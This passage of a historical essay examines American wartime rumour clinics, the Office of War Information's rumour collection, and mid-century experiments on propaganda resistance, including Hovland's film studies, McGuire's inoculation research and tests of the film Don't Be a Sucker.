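| Wedge-driving, expressing hostility to some group | 66% | The Russians were greasing their guns with butter sent as American aid |
| Bogey, expressing fear | 25% | The Japanese had wiped out the fleet at Pearl Harbor |
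| Pipe-dream, expressing a wish | 2% | Hitler would die within a year |
| Unclassified | 7% | |

These shares depend on how the rumours were collected. The magazine articles had asked readers for "wild, damaging, morale-eroding stories", and few people would count a prediction of Hitler's death as one of those. If many of the 1,000 rumours came in response to that appeal, wishful rumours probably made up more than 2% of those in conversation. But hostile rumours do seem to have predominated. The Office of War Information, the federal agency that coordinated war news, collected 4,500 rumours by other means and also found that the largest group expressed hatred of somebody other than the enemy.

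Few of these rumours seem to have come from Germany. *Life* blamed German short-wave broadcasts for exploiting American divisions, but Knapp thought the Axis had probably inspired only a small percentage. The Office of War Information compared particular rumours with themes in enemy propaganda and found little relation. The clinics were therefore dealing mainly with Americans' prejudices and frustrations, and only occasionally with an influence operation. Refuting a planted story can expose whoever planted it, but there is often nobody to expose when neighbours have made up a story because they dislike the people in it.

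### Whether people believed fewer rumours

None of the histories describes a test comparing a town with a clinic to a similar town without one. The nearest thing to an experiment took place just before the *Herald*'s column began and measured the effect of a speech by the president.

On 20 February 1942 Knapp asked about 200 students whether they thought the losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than the Navy's official report had stated. Allport and Postman write that 68% thought they were. On 23 February Roosevelt gave a radio speech denying the rumours and repeating the official account of the losses. A few days later Knapp put the same question to a similar group. About two-thirds of the students who had missed the speech believed the losses were greater than reported, compared with about 44% of those who had heard or read it.

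A report from the time, The Harvard Crimson's *Rumors and Propaganda Broadcast On Radio Aid Axis, Allport Thinks*, gives 48% for the second test. The two accounts agree if 48% refers to the whole second group and about one student in six had missed the speech. If so, the fall from 68% to 48% is better evidence of the speech's effect than the gap between those who heard Roosevelt and those who didn't. Students who trusted him may have been more likely to listen, which would exaggerate the gap but could not lower the figure for the whole group. The president's denial therefore seems to have changed the minds of about a fifth of the students within days. Nearly half remained unconvinced, and neither account mentions a later test of whether the effect lasted.

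The unconvinced students were not necessarily gullible. The New England Historical Society says the administration had kept the extent of the losses from the public, and Allport and Postman partly blamed distrust of wartime censorship. The test counted believing the official figure as correct, so it measured trust in the government as much as the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

Floyd Allport of Syracuse University, Gordon's elder brother, published the main survey of who believed rumours with M. Lepkin in 1945, as "Wartime Rumors of Waste and Special Privilege". They tested twelve false rumours about rationing on a cross-section of 537 Syracuse residents. Time summarised the results in *Who Believes Rumors?*. The most popular rumour, believed by 45%, was that a prominent official had three cars and a large underground tank of petrol for his own use. Only 13% believed that tankers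 were dumping petrol at sea because the storage tanks on land were full.

Time also reports that one citizen in four believed at least one of the rumours, even partly, which cannot be right if 45% believed one particular rumour. A quarter may have been the average share who believed each rumour. That would fit the two figures Time gives, but this is a guess.

People who objected to rationing or opposed Roosevelt's New Deal were among the most likely to believe rumours. People with relatives or close friends in combat overseas believed fewer rumours than people making smaller sacrifices. Men believed more rumours than women, probably, Floyd Allport thought, because they were more hostile to rationing and heard more rumours. He named frustration, a guilty conscience and the love of a good story as the chief reasons people listened to rumours.

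Syracuse had its own rumour clinic, so a survey there could also compare regular readers of its column with everyone else. Time's summary has no figures for such a comparison. If regular readers believed fewer rumours, the column might not be the reason. People who supported rationing and trusted the government would be more likely to enjoy a weekly column that defended both, and the survey found that opponents of rationing and the New Deal believed more rumours. An investigator could reduce this problem by comparing readers with non-readers who held the same political views. It would be better still to deliver the column to some streets and not others, and then question both. The comparison could also hide a benefit, because a weekly rumour column would introduce readers to stories they had not yet heard.

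All twelve rumours were also false, so the survey could not show whether a "rumor conscious" public had become better at telling true stories from false ones or only more sceptical in general. Nobody seems to have tested people on true stories.

Gordon Allport's claims became more modest over time. In 1947 he and Postman wrote that it was hard to measure whether the clinics had reduced rumour, though they thought the clinics had given the public a certain "rumor immunity". Miller had made a similar promise for the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. In 1954 Allport doubted whether exposing a rumour changed deep prejudice, and thought that at most it warned people whose prejudices were mild or negligible. This was a large concession, because two-thirds of the rumours Knapp classified expressed hostility to some group.

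### The quarrel with the Office of War Information

Roosevelt created the Office of War Information in June 1942, and it took over the government's stalled work on rumour. The office argued against the clinics' approach in *Rumours in Wartime* (1943), a paper for newspaper editors and civic groups. Britain's Home Intelligence unit circulated a copy to its staff and called the paper "almost completely in line" with its own findings.

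The paper lists seven dangers in fighting rumours. A campaign might spread the rumours it denied, or circulate more of them than it managed to refute. It might create general unease, or persuade people that enemy propaganda was cleverer than it was. Denying only some kinds of rumour might leave others to circulate more freely, and the people running a campaign might answer only the rumours that offended them. A campaign might also make the community too "rumor-conscious", the phrase Knapp had used for his goal.

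The Office worried most about hate rumours. It had noticed that when someone exposed one, another expressing the same hatred took its place, and it concluded that the hatred did more damage than the false details. It therefore advised editors never to print a hate rumour alone, even to deny it, but to put it in a long list of similar accusations, such as that the British, big business, labour, farmers, Catholics, Jews, Baptists and Stalin were all "getting rich on the war". Readers would then realise that people made the same charge against everybody.

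The idea is ingenious, but the Office reported no test of it, and an editor who followed the advice would print eight accusations where the *Herald* had printed one. The two sides disagreed less about how much refutation could achieve than their quarrel suggests. The Office accepted that facts could help people who repeated a hate rumour thoughtlessly without feeling much hatred, which is nearly what Allport wrote in 1954. He and Postman had proposed that the strength of a rumour depends on its importance multiplied by the ambiguity of the facts. A newspaper cannot make a war less important, so it has to reduce the ambiguity, and the Office wanted to do this by "blanketing" rumours with information that did not mention them. But Allport and Postman also counted distrust of the news as a source of ambiguity, and more official information does little for people who think officials are lying.

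The clinics replied that ignoring a rumour did not make it go away. According to Atlas Obscura, experts at the Boston clinic compared a rumour to an infection, and thought that airing and answering it in public did less harm than letting it spread. The Office attacked the local clinics' research methods in a report, Allport criticised the report, and relations between the Office and the Boston clinic broke down.

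The Office also wanted to control the clinics. In October 1942 it issued guidelines for them and sent new groups a long questionnaire. Groups that completed it received a "rumor bible", which required a project director, a research director, an educational director, analytical assistants, field reporters and an advisory council. Few volunteer groups could fill all these roles. The bible used examples from the *Herald* to illustrate mistakes to avoid. In 1943 the Office told the *New York Times* that attempts to stop rumours helped to spread them.

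The Office of War Information's own project collected rumours and seldom answered them directly. Field staff of various federal agencies recruited dentists, beauty-shop operators, policemen and librarians to write down what they heard. The reports went to Eugene Horowitz in Washington, who sorted them by state and subject, according to the Library of Congress' *The World War II Rumor Project Collection* (1995). Karey's *The Rumor Project* quotes the Office's advice that a taxi driver made a good reporter because he could listen to a conversation without having to join in. Teachers also collected rumours and jokes from their pupils, but some removed items to "show the best of their pupils", so the school material probably understates how crude the talk was.

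The reporters did not give the names of the people they overheard. Organisers still worried about how the reporting would look, and one document warned against letting a community feel "that a Gestapo is being organized". The Library of Congress's *World War II's "Rumor Control" Project* reproduces the page, where an editor underlined "Gestapo" and wrote "can't say in a govt. document" in the margin.

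The Office hoped to use the reports to find out what the public had not been told. Hall (2021), in *New Collection Online*, quotes a draft describing rumours as a guide to "information gaps which need to be filled". Someone in Indiana had asked why the government would not tell people about the fighting in the Aleutian Islands, and someone in Utah was sure that Pearl Harbor had been much worse than officials admitted. Hall says concern about such rumours led the government to report more of the war's progress, which was arguably the project's most useful result. But Karey found little in the files to show what specific steps officials took, or whether they worked.

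The clinics had closed by the end of the war. The New England Historical Society blames the Office, while Behavioral Scientist says they closed as wartime rumour died down in 1943. Both explanations may be right, since Allport and Postman also thought that rumours subsided as the public began to trust the news. The government did not shut down every column, though. The *Nevada State Journal* in Reno was still printing one in August 1944.

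### Whether refuting a rumour spreads it

The Office based its warning on its experience with rumours and had no experiment to support it. Psychologists have since found a reason it could be right. Time's *How to Combat Gossip* explains that people tend to treat a familiar claim as more likely to be true, and hearing a rumour makes it more familiar. A reader who sees the story in italics on Sunday might remember it a month later but forget the word "Fact" underneath.

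A rumour column's effect on a whole town depends on how many people have already heard the rumour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a column has 100,000 readers and that its refutation cuts belief among those who had already heard the rumour from half to a quarter. If 10,000 readers had heard it, the column stops 2,500 people believing it, but does net harm if it leaves more than about 3% of the other 90,000 believing a rumour they would otherwise never have heard. If 60,000 had heard it, the column stops 15,000 people believing it, and does net harm only if it leaves more than 37.5% of the other 40,000 believing it. These sums leave out readers who later hear the rumour from somebody else and recognise it as false because of the column.

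Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested the most worrying case, in which a correction introduces people to a false claim, in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). In three experiments with 1,718 participants, some people read corrections of false claims that were new to them, and others saw neither the claims nor the corrections. A week later, those who had read the corrections did not, overall, hold stronger misconceptions than the others. This is good evidence against the Office's fear as a general rule, but it doesn't show what happens after months, or when a reader glances at the rumour and skips the answer. Participants in an experiment are also unlikely to badly want to believe the false claims, whereas many people wanted to believe stories about Jews avoiding the draft.

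Behavioral Scientist's review says that some studies find direct refutation of rumours successful, while others find its effects small and short-lived. It cites evidence that corrections work better when they come from professional fact-checkers or present the facts in a graph. It also reports that the political scientist Adam Berinsky found refutations of false rumours about Barack Obama's health-care law more successful when they came from a Republican than from a Democrat or a neutral source. By that logic, the *Herald* would have done better to quote a soldier with a grudge against the Army about canteen prices than to quote the Army's public relations office.

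The clinics' rule of choosing the most persistent rumours made sense on both counts, since most readers would already have heard them. It is harder to defend printing the story of a factory worker whose head exploded after a perm, because the column probably introduced many readers to it. During the racial unrest of the late 1960s, dozens of American cities avoided this problem by opening telephone lines that people could call to ask whether a rumour was true. Chicago's reportedly took more than 35,000 calls in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination. A telephone line reaches fewer people than a newspaper, but its staff need only discuss a rumour with people who have already heard it.

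## US Army lessons and the origin of inoculation theory

In the autumn of 1944, when most of the rumour clinics had closed, the US Army began giving soldiers a booklet about propaganda to read and discuss. *What Is Propaganda?* was one of 42 pamphlets in the GI Roundtable series, which the American Historical Association produced at the War Department's request (American Historical Association, 2009). The Army printed more than 200,000 copies of each pamphlet and distributed the series to about four million servicemen and women. In the notes for discussion leaders, the Association promised that debating the question in the title would "inoculate our citizens" against the effects that the enemies of democracy wanted propaganda to have. Miller had also promised to "immunize" students. Neither offered any evidence for these promises, but within twenty years psychologists had made the metaphor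 precise enough to test.

### What soldiers read about propaganda

Soldiers learned that the propagandist's main tools were suggestion, hints, appeals to what an audience already wanted, slogans and symbols, and prestige. Suggestion meant making a broad, flat statement in simple language and never admitting another side. Examples included Hitler's claim that the Jews had sold out Germany in the First World War and an advertisement claiming that a vitamin cured tiredness. Much of this overlapped with the seven devices, and the list of further reading included Lee and Lee's book on Coughlin.

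The tone was much calmer than the Institute's. The main advice was "Don't be afraid of it", and the American Historical Association blamed earlier speakers and writers for making propaganda a national bogeyman. It argued that propaganda needed fertile ground and that events usually did more to change opinion. In the early spring of 1940, 7 in 100 Americans told George Gallup's pollsters that their country should go to war with Germany. The fighting in Flanders followed, and within a month the figure was 16 in 100. Goebbels's job was easy while German armies were winning but became much harder after they began to lose.

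The Gallup figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Americans knew about Flanders only from newspapers and radio. The polls therefore can't separate the effect of the battle from the effect of how journalists reported it. The Association also thought that people stopped fearing propaganda once they recognised it, and cited the British response to Lord Haw-Haw. This was a poor example, since Britons who knew he was a propagandist still spread stories about his uncanny knowledge of their town hall clocks.

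The booklet's most useful advice was to ask whether somebody was consciously trying to influence the reader and then, separately, whether the claims were true. The Institute's readers had often learned that something was propaganda without learning whether to believe it. The booklet told soldiers to check claims by comparing independent reports, which was sound advice but hard to follow in a barracks or on a troopship.

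### An army with its own propaganda

The American Historical Association defined propaganda as ideas or beliefs that somebody spreads intentionally. It rejected the view that only messages with bad aims counted, because that would exclude Sam Adams's writings for the American Revolution. By this definition, the Army also produced propaganda. The Hollywood director Frank Capra made the seven *Why We Fight* films for it to explain the war to men who had grown up since the First World War (Cardwell, *Film and Motivation*, 1991). The Army also made a film warning against demagogues.

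The Association was open about this in general terms. It called propaganda a necessary tool for promoting a national war effort, and wrote that it kept up the morale of the men fighting in the battle zones. Discussion leaders could ask whether propaganda might serve the public interest. You can consistently teach people to judge propaganda while showing them some that you believe to be true. But the Army did not leave soldiers free to reach their own judgements. At least five people in the War Department reviewed each pamphlet, and officials censored one on universal military training. The historians wanted readers to discuss the booklets as equals, while the Army wanted a leader to shape the discussion. Theodore Blegen, the project's director, resigned in the summer of 1944 because the slow reviews and the censorship distressed him.

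Frederick Osborn's Information and Education Division was responsible for the booklets. Its Research Branch ran experiments on whether the films changed soldiers' minds, but put much less effort into evaluating the booklets. The American Historical Association's *Constructing a Postwar World* (2002) describes five research teams testing soldiers' opinions of a pamphlet on war marriages, but no test of the one on propaganda. An officer who visited eight West Coast bases after the war found the series popular, though soldiers often seemed to be reading it out of boredom. The same history calls the series an "abject failure" by the goals of the people who started it, but they wanted to prevent unrest among returning soldiers, so this verdict doesn't show whether anyone became better at judging propaganda.

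### What the *Why We Fight* films changed

The Social Science Research Council summarised the film experiments in June 1949, shortly before Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published them in *Experiments on Mass Communication*. The three psychologists compared men who had seen a film with men who had not, using *The Battle of Britain* as their main example. Every orientation film they studied produced sizeable gains in factual knowledge. The films did less to change opinions about the facts and had little or no effect on motivation, although much of their purpose was to make soldiers want to fight.

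This is far better evidence than the Gallup polls for the booklet's claim that people overrate propaganda. But it concerns individual films, and propagandists usually repeat their messages. In one study the researchers questioned men soon after a showing and again much later. By then the men had forgotten many of the facts, but some changes in opinion had lasted and a few had grown. Hovland and his colleagues called this growth the "sleeper effect". They suggested that some men had at first discounted the film because they distrusted its makers, and later remembered the argument but forgot where it came from.

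They also found that opinions moved less among men who thought a film was "propagandistic" than among men who thought it was "informational". This does not necessarily support the Institute's idea that recognising propaganda helps people resist it. Hovland and Walter Weiss pointed out in a 1951 paper, which Schramm reprints, that people who suspect the mass media may be harder to persuade in general. To avoid this problem, they gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article when the source was trustworthy, and 7% when it was not. The students learned the facts equally well in both cases.

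Distrust of a source therefore protects people, at least at first. When Hovland and Weiss questioned the students again four weeks later, agreement had fallen for articles from trusted sources and risen for articles from distrusted ones. The protection people get from learning to ask who is speaking may fade in the same way, unless they remember the source for as long as they remember the message.

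### One side or both

Early in 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected the war to end too soon, and ordered its officers to impress on them how much remained to be done. Producers of Army programmes often disagreed about whether to mention the other side's arguments. Some thought this would only raise doubts, while others thought that men who already disagreed would spend the programme rehearsing their objections and resent hearing them ignored. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield used the order as a chance to test the two views.

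Army researchers prepared two radio programmes in which a commentator concluded that the war with Japan would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided version ran for fifteen minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the size of its army and the determination of its people. The two-sided version kept all of this and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. The commentator still took the same position and gave the opposing case much less time.

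In the first week of April, men in eight training companies filled in an anonymous questionnaire with questions about Japan hidden among others. The following week one platoon from each company, chosen at random, heard the one-sided programme at its usual orientation meeting, another heard the two-sided programme, and a third heard neither. All three then answered the questions about Japan again, on a form that appeared to ask what they thought of the programme or of their meetings. The researchers matched each man's two forms by details such as date of birth and ended up with 625 men.

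To measure the effect, the researchers took the percentage of men whose estimate had lengthened by at least six months and subtracted the percentage whose estimate had shortened. They then subtracted the same difference for the men who had heard no programme, which removed the effect of a week's war news.

| Men | Net effect of one-sided programme | Net effect of two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
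| All who first expected less than two years of war | 36% | 48% |
| All who first expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| All who had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| All high-school graduates | 35% | 49% |
| Non-graduates expecting a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Non-graduates expecting a long war | 64% | −3% |
| Graduates expecting a short war | 30% | 44% |
| Graduates expecting a long war | 39% | 54% |

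Overall the two programmes did about equally well. The last four rows show that the two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including graduates who already agreed with the commentator. The one-sided programme did better only among non-graduates who already expected a long war, perhaps because some of them had never thought of the American advantages until the two-sided programme listed them. So it is a little misleading to say, as textbooks do, that two-sided messages work better on educated people and on opponents, and one-sided messages on the less educated and those who already agree.

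That group was small, probably fewer than thirty men for each programme. Hovland and his colleagues calculated that a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But they compared several groups, and men in the same platoon talk to each other, so the true figure was probably higher. They decided not to repeat the experiment at another camp because the news from the Pacific was changing too fast.

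The two-sided programme had an unforeseen fault. Like the one-sided version, it did not mention that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could not take a position on it. A few days before the soldiers heard the programmes, the Soviet Union had announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what the programme had left out, 23% of those who heard the two-sided version wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided version. Among men who expected a short war and a lot of Soviet help, only 37% thought the two-sided programme had done a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided one. The researchers concluded that a speaker who claims to cover both sides has to include every important objection the audience already knows, or the message may backfire.

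Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after victory in Europe, so the men who had expected a short war were right. The experiment measured how well the Army could move soldiers to its own view, so the programmes counted as successful when they persuaded these men that the war would be long. Men who ignored the broadcast ended up with better estimates, though the commentator can't be blamed for not knowing about the atomic bomb.

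### When the other side answers

Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, describes the Army experiment as a search for ways to make soldiers resistant to optimism. But the soldiers did not hear the opposing case afterwards, so the experiment could not show which programme gave lasting protection. Lumsdaine and another psychologist, Irving Janis, tested this in a 1953 study.

High-school students heard one of two versions of a recorded programme. Both concluded that the Soviet Union could not make atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years, but one gave only the supporting arguments, while the other also mentioned arguments against. A week later, half of each group heard a different speaker argue that the Soviet Union probably had the bomb already and would be producing it in quantity within two years. The researchers then compared the students' estimates with those they had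 given before the experiment.

| First programme | Net share holding a changed opinion, no opposing speaker | Net share after hearing the opposing speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

When listeners heard no reply, the two programmes were almost equally persuasive. After a reply, the one-sided programme had hardly any effect, while the two-sided programme kept nearly all of its effect. An experiment that stopped after the first programme, as the Army's had, would have given no reason to prefer either version. Lumsdaine and Janis explained that listeners to the two-sided version had already met the objections in a setting that still led to the speaker's conclusion, so they could discount them later. They described such a listener as "inoculated".

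Here too, listeners held on to a poor belief. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, a few months after the students heard the recordings, and the opposing speaker had been closer to the truth. The two-sided programme made students less likely to abandon the first answer they had accepted, but it did not make them better judges of the question.

It was also unclear which part of the programme had protected them. The two-sided version contained both arguments for the conclusion and objections to it, and perhaps the objections alone would have been enough.

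### McGuire's germ-free beliefs

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, tried to answer this in a series of experiments published between 1961 and 1964. He took the comparison with medicine literally. Someone who grows up in a germ-free environment looks healthy but has no defences, so the first infection does great damage. Good food and rest help, but a vaccine does more, because a weak dose of the germ makes the body prepare for a strong one. McGuire thought that people who avoid opposing arguments similarly feel very sure of their beliefs but are badly prepared to defend them.

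To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that nobody around his students ever attacked. After trying several topics, he settled on everyday health advice. Almost all the students agreed that people should brush their teeth after every meal, see a doctor at least once a year and have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis, and that penicillin had been a great benefit to mankind. According to Vinson, at least three-quarters of the students tested marked 15 on a 15-point scale for such statements. McGuire called these beliefs cultural truisms.

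The experiments followed roughly the same steps:

1. Students received a defence of a truism. A supportive defence gave reasons to believe it. A refutational defence mentioned some arguments against it and then refuted them.
2. Either straight away or some days later, they read a strong attack on the same truism, in the form of an authoritative-sounding essay.
3. They rated how far they agreed with the truism. McGuire compared their ratings with those of students who had read only the attack, and of students who had read nothing.

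A supportive essay on annual medical check-ups explained that they catch illness early. A refutational essay raised the objection that check-ups for everybody would swamp the medical services, and showed why it was wrong. To keep students from realising that anyone was trying to persuade them, McGuire told them they were helping to develop a test of analytical thinking and asked them to underline the main clause in each paragraph.

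In the first experiment, which McGuire ran with Demetrios Papageorgis, students read the attack two days after the defence. Students who read neither rated the truisms at 12.62. Those who read only the attack rated them at 6.64, so a single essay made many students doubt something they had thought beyond question. Students who had first read a supportive defence averaged 7.39, hardly better than those with no defence. Those who had first read a refutational defence averaged a little over 10, so the refutations prevented about three-fifths of the drop.

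Before the attack, however, the supportive essays had seemed to work best. Students who had just read one rated the truisms at 14.34. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Anyone who judged a programme by its pupils' confidence at the end would have chosen the supportive essays, which gave almost no protection against the attack.

### Threat and prepared answers

McGuire thought that people left truisms undefended because they had no practice in defending them and, not realising that anyone might attack them, no motive to do so. A refutational defence dealt with both problems. Merely mentioning an objection was a threat, because it showed people that their belief was vulnerable and gave them a reason to prepare. The refutation then supplied answers. A supportive essay provided no threat, so students had little reason to pay attention to arguments for something they thought obvious.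 Later researchers often make the threat explicit by warning people that somebody is likely to attack their view.

If prepared answers were all that mattered, refuting one set of objections would not protect people against different ones. McGuire tested this in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961) with 168 students, who read all the material in one two-hour session. The table gives average ratings after an attack for students who read their defence before the attack.

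| Defence before the attack | Attack used the arguments already refuted | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | Not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both kinds | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read no attack and no defence averaged 12.44. Refutation alone therefore gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had covered and none against new ones. Adding supportive material greatly improved protection against new arguments, although supportive material alone gave no reliable protection. This fits fairly well with McGuire's account, in which the refutation worried students enough to make them want reasons for their belief, and the supportive essay provided them.

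The result against new arguments was surprising because refutation alone had protected people against them in earlier experiments. In one, with a week between defence and attack, students who had read only the attack fell to 5.73, while those who had read refutations of different arguments stayed at 8.70. McGuire thought that people need time to find their own arguments after the threat has motivated them. He expected the protection to grow for a while and then fade as the motivation wore off. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing separate experiments. In a later experiment with no delay, refuting different arguments blocked about 30% of the attack's effect, but the attack was so weak that the gain could have been due to chance.

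There is little direct evidence that the threat prompted people to think. In the experiment with the week's delay, students who had read refutations wrote down slightly more arguments for their beliefs than students who had not, but the difference was well within what chance might produce. Judges rated the quality of the arguments at 3.19 out of 5 for students who had read refutations and 3.01 for the others.

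A clearer difference appeared when students rated the credibility of the attack. Those who had read no defence gave it about 54 points out of 70, and those who had read refutations gave it about 46, even when the refutations had dealt with other arguments. This suggests a simpler explanation for the protection: after seeing two objections refuted, a reader may assume that the next one is wrong too. Such general scepticism towards critics of the belief would protect people equally well from bad objections and good ones, and McGuire had no way to tell these apart. He had written both the attacks and the defences for the experiment, and afterwards he told students not to believe something just because they had read it there.

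### What happens with beliefs people argue about

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) replicated the main result, though with a smaller effect. It gave 679 students at three Dutch universities a supportive defence, a refutational one or none, and then an attack two to seven days later. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no defence, 2.40 among those with a supportive defence and 1.40 among those who had read refutations. Inoculation with refutations thus prevented a little over a third of the fall. It worked for the claim that investing in education is important. For the claim about antibiotics, which reused McGuire's essays, students who had read refutations did not do significantly better than those with no defence.

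Fransen and colleagues had more trouble finding suitable beliefs than McGuire had. In a pilot study, none of his truisms reached the required score of 13 out of 15, and they had to use a modified version of the one about antibiotics. Even then, 188 of the students who began the main experiment could not go on to the second part because they scored below 10 on at least one belief. The result therefore applies to people who already agreed firmly with the beliefs.

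Unlike the belief in brushing one's teeth, most political opinions are often challenged. Someone who supports a trade union or opposes a war has usually heard the other side many times, from relatives as well as newspapers, and already knows that the belief is open to attack. An essay that points this out therefore adds little threat. McGuire made a similar point in 1961. He predicted that supportive arguments would work better for controversial beliefs than for truisms, because people would want them, and that people might avoid refutations that reminded them of strong arguments against their own side. He also warned against applying his findings to attacks by friends or by someone physically present, since his students had only read essays he gave them.

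Even truisms can be wrong. Doctors no longer recommend a yearly chest X-ray for everybody, so a student whom McGuire had inoculated against arguments opposing yearly X-rays would have been slower to accept the better advice. Inoculation protects whatever belief the experimenter picks, so the experimenter needs other evidence that the belief is true.

McGuire's defences differed from the Institute's lessons, although both were described in medical terms. His students learned answers to specific objections to a specific belief. They did not learn to recognise testimonials or glittering generalities, and nobody told them they were reading propaganda. Many present-day inoculation campaigns teach people to spot manipulation techniques on any subject, which is closer to Miller's method than to McGuire's. Fransen and colleagues point out that the two methods probably work differently, and that a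 message may still influence people's beliefs even when they know it is misleading.

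## Anti-prejudice films and the Springfield Plan

From 1939 Miller tried out his ideas across a whole city by helping the schools of Springfield, Massachusetts, teach against racial and religious prejudice. The lessons became known as the Springfield Plan. *One community's total war against prejudice* (Johnson, 2006) traces the plan's ideas to the Institute for Propaganda Analysis. The plan's other main advocates were the city's school superintendent, John Granrud, and the National Conference of Christians and Jews.

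Some Springfield lessons taught pupils to recognise racist propaganda, as the Institute's lessons did, but much of the work had little to do with analysing messages. Schiffrin describes ninth-graders who interviewed a foreign-born resident of the city and wrote the person's biography, and classes that made books about folk music. Clarence Chatto, who wrote about the plan in 1944, thought children learned to treat other Americans as equals "by doing just that on the school playground and in the classroom". Adults could take citizenship classes in local factories.

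The plan became famous. The *March of Time* newsreel covered it, and Warner Bros. released a short film, *It Happened in Springfield*, in 1945. Detroit, New York, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and San Diego adopted similar programmes, and school administrators travelled to Springfield to watch the classes. Visitors could see children of different backgrounds working together politely, but they couldn't tell what the children thought of each other's families or whether they had got on just as well before 1939.

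Miller called the plan an "experiment in education for citizenship" in the title of a 1944 article. Schiffrin mentions no comparison between Springfield's pupils and those of a similar city, and without one nobody could tell whether the plan reduced prejudice. Even if it did, nobody could tell whether the propaganda lessons or the interviews with neighbours caused the change.

The plan began to fall apart in 1945 and closed in 1947. Critics accused Miller of being anti-Catholic, and the *Brooklyn Tablet*, a Catholic newspaper, attacked his lectures on teaching tolerance. Johnson links the plan's end to the anticommunist campaign against progressive teachers in the late 1940s. Schiffrin also mentions the investigations of the 1950s, which came too late to have ended the plan but damaged similar programmes. The end of the war may also have hurt the plan, since appeals to national unity had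 become less urgent. The plan had received plenty of publicity, but its supporters had no results to show critics.

### *Don't Be a Sucker*

Researchers learned much more from *Don't Be a Sucker*, a short film the US Army Signal Corps made for the armed forces during the war. A shortened version later played in cinemas and schools.

The film opens with ordinary people being cheated, such as a train passenger who loses most of his money to card sharps. Then a young man called Mike stops to listen to a street speaker, who urges "real Americans" to take back the jobs held by Black people and by "rich aliens with foreign accents". Mike, a Mason, nods along until the speaker attacks the Masons. A refugee professor draws him aside and tells him that he heard the same kind of speech in Berlin.

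In a flashback in *Don't Be a Sucker*, a Nazi speaker names one minority after another. When he attacks the Jews, the crowd edges away from Anton, a Jewish student, and when he attacks the Catholics, it leaves Eric standing alone. The speaker promises everything to Hans, a "pure German", who ends up in a nameless grave. Mike tears up the speaker's pamphlet. The film includes the line "Let's not think about 'we' and 'they.' Let's think about 'us'!"

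The film-makers were therefore teaching viewers to recognise the technique of dividing people in order to rule them. They were also making propaganda for tolerance, which appealed more to self-interest than to sympathy for minorities.

### How researchers tested the film

The American Jewish Committee, a civil rights organisation that paid for much of this research, studied the film in 1947. Cooper and Schneider (1948) describe two stages in a report also called *Don't Be a Sucker*.

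The researchers first looked for possible effects. They showed the film to 44 adults from two church groups, a Columbia sociology class and a YMCA hostel. Each adult used a Program Analyzer, a device with buttons for recording like, dislike or indifference as they watched. The researchers then interviewed each group. At a Manhattan girls' high school, which had shown the film during Brotherhood Week, they interviewed 24 pupils individually and 80 in their classes a week later, and gave another 326 a questionnaire.

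The researchers used these sessions to decide what to measure in an experiment at a mixed high school in Long Island City, New York. They randomly divided all the second-year pupils into two groups of about 500. At an assembly, one group saw *Don't Be a Sucker* and a film about vaccination. The other saw the vaccination film and a travelogue about South America. Teachers were told not to discuss the films.

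Four weeks later both groups answered 100 questions, none of which mentioned the film. About one in five concerned prejudice or Nazi Germany. This avoided the worst faults of most earlier tests of propaganda lessons, because there was a randomly chosen control group and a delay before testing, and pupils had no hint of which answers the researchers hoped for.

The experiment still had weaknesses. The researchers removed some pupils to make the two groups' backgrounds match, leaving 368 who had seen the film and 491 who had not. Losing about a quarter of one group and hardly any of the other could have undone some of the benefit of random assignment, though reassuringly the groups did not differ significantly on any question unrelated to the film. Nobody went on to expose the pupils to a real demagogue, so the experiment measured what the film taught them and not whether it helped them resist.

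### What changed and what did not

The film changed some pupils' beliefs about both Germany and America, as these results from Cooper and Schneider show.

| Statement or measure | Pupils | No film | Film | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Nazis persecuted Catholics as much as Jews | Catholics | 61% | 72% | Yes |
| Same statement | Others | 42% | 50% | No |
| Hitler ended the depression and improved life for "pure Germans" before the war | Protestants | 52% | 26% | Yes |
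| In a depression, jobs should go first to people born in America | Academic-course pupils from American-born families, with some prejudice | 49% | 27% | Yes |
| What happened under the Nazis could never happen in America | All | 29% | 29% | No |
| Hardly anyone in America would listen to a man spreading race hate | Less prejudiced | 19% | 29% | Yes |
| Same statement | More prejudiced | 32% | 26% | No |
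| Little or no prejudice against Black people and Jews | All | 33% | 38% | No |

Catholics learned how German Catholics had suffered, and Protestants learned that Hitler had not been good even for the Germans he favoured. Cooper and Schneider thought the scene in which the crowd backs away from Anton and Eric had made viewers conscious of their own group, and so more attentive to the part of the film meant for them.

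However, some of what pupils learned was false. The Nazis persecuted many Catholics, but they tried to kill every Jew in Europe, so the statement about Catholics is false. Cooper and Schneider deliberately chose extreme wording and counted agreement as a success, even when the film left Catholic pupils believing something untrue. The statement about Hitler was partly true, since German unemployment did fall sharply before the war. Neither question measures whether pupils became better at telling true claims from false ones.

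The researchers asked pupils to cross out words they disliked, as Watson had done in 1925, and found that more of them had also come to dislike soapbox speakers. They counted this as a success too, although trade unionists and preachers also spoke from soapboxes. It looks like a small case of the general scepticism that Miller had said analysis would not cause.

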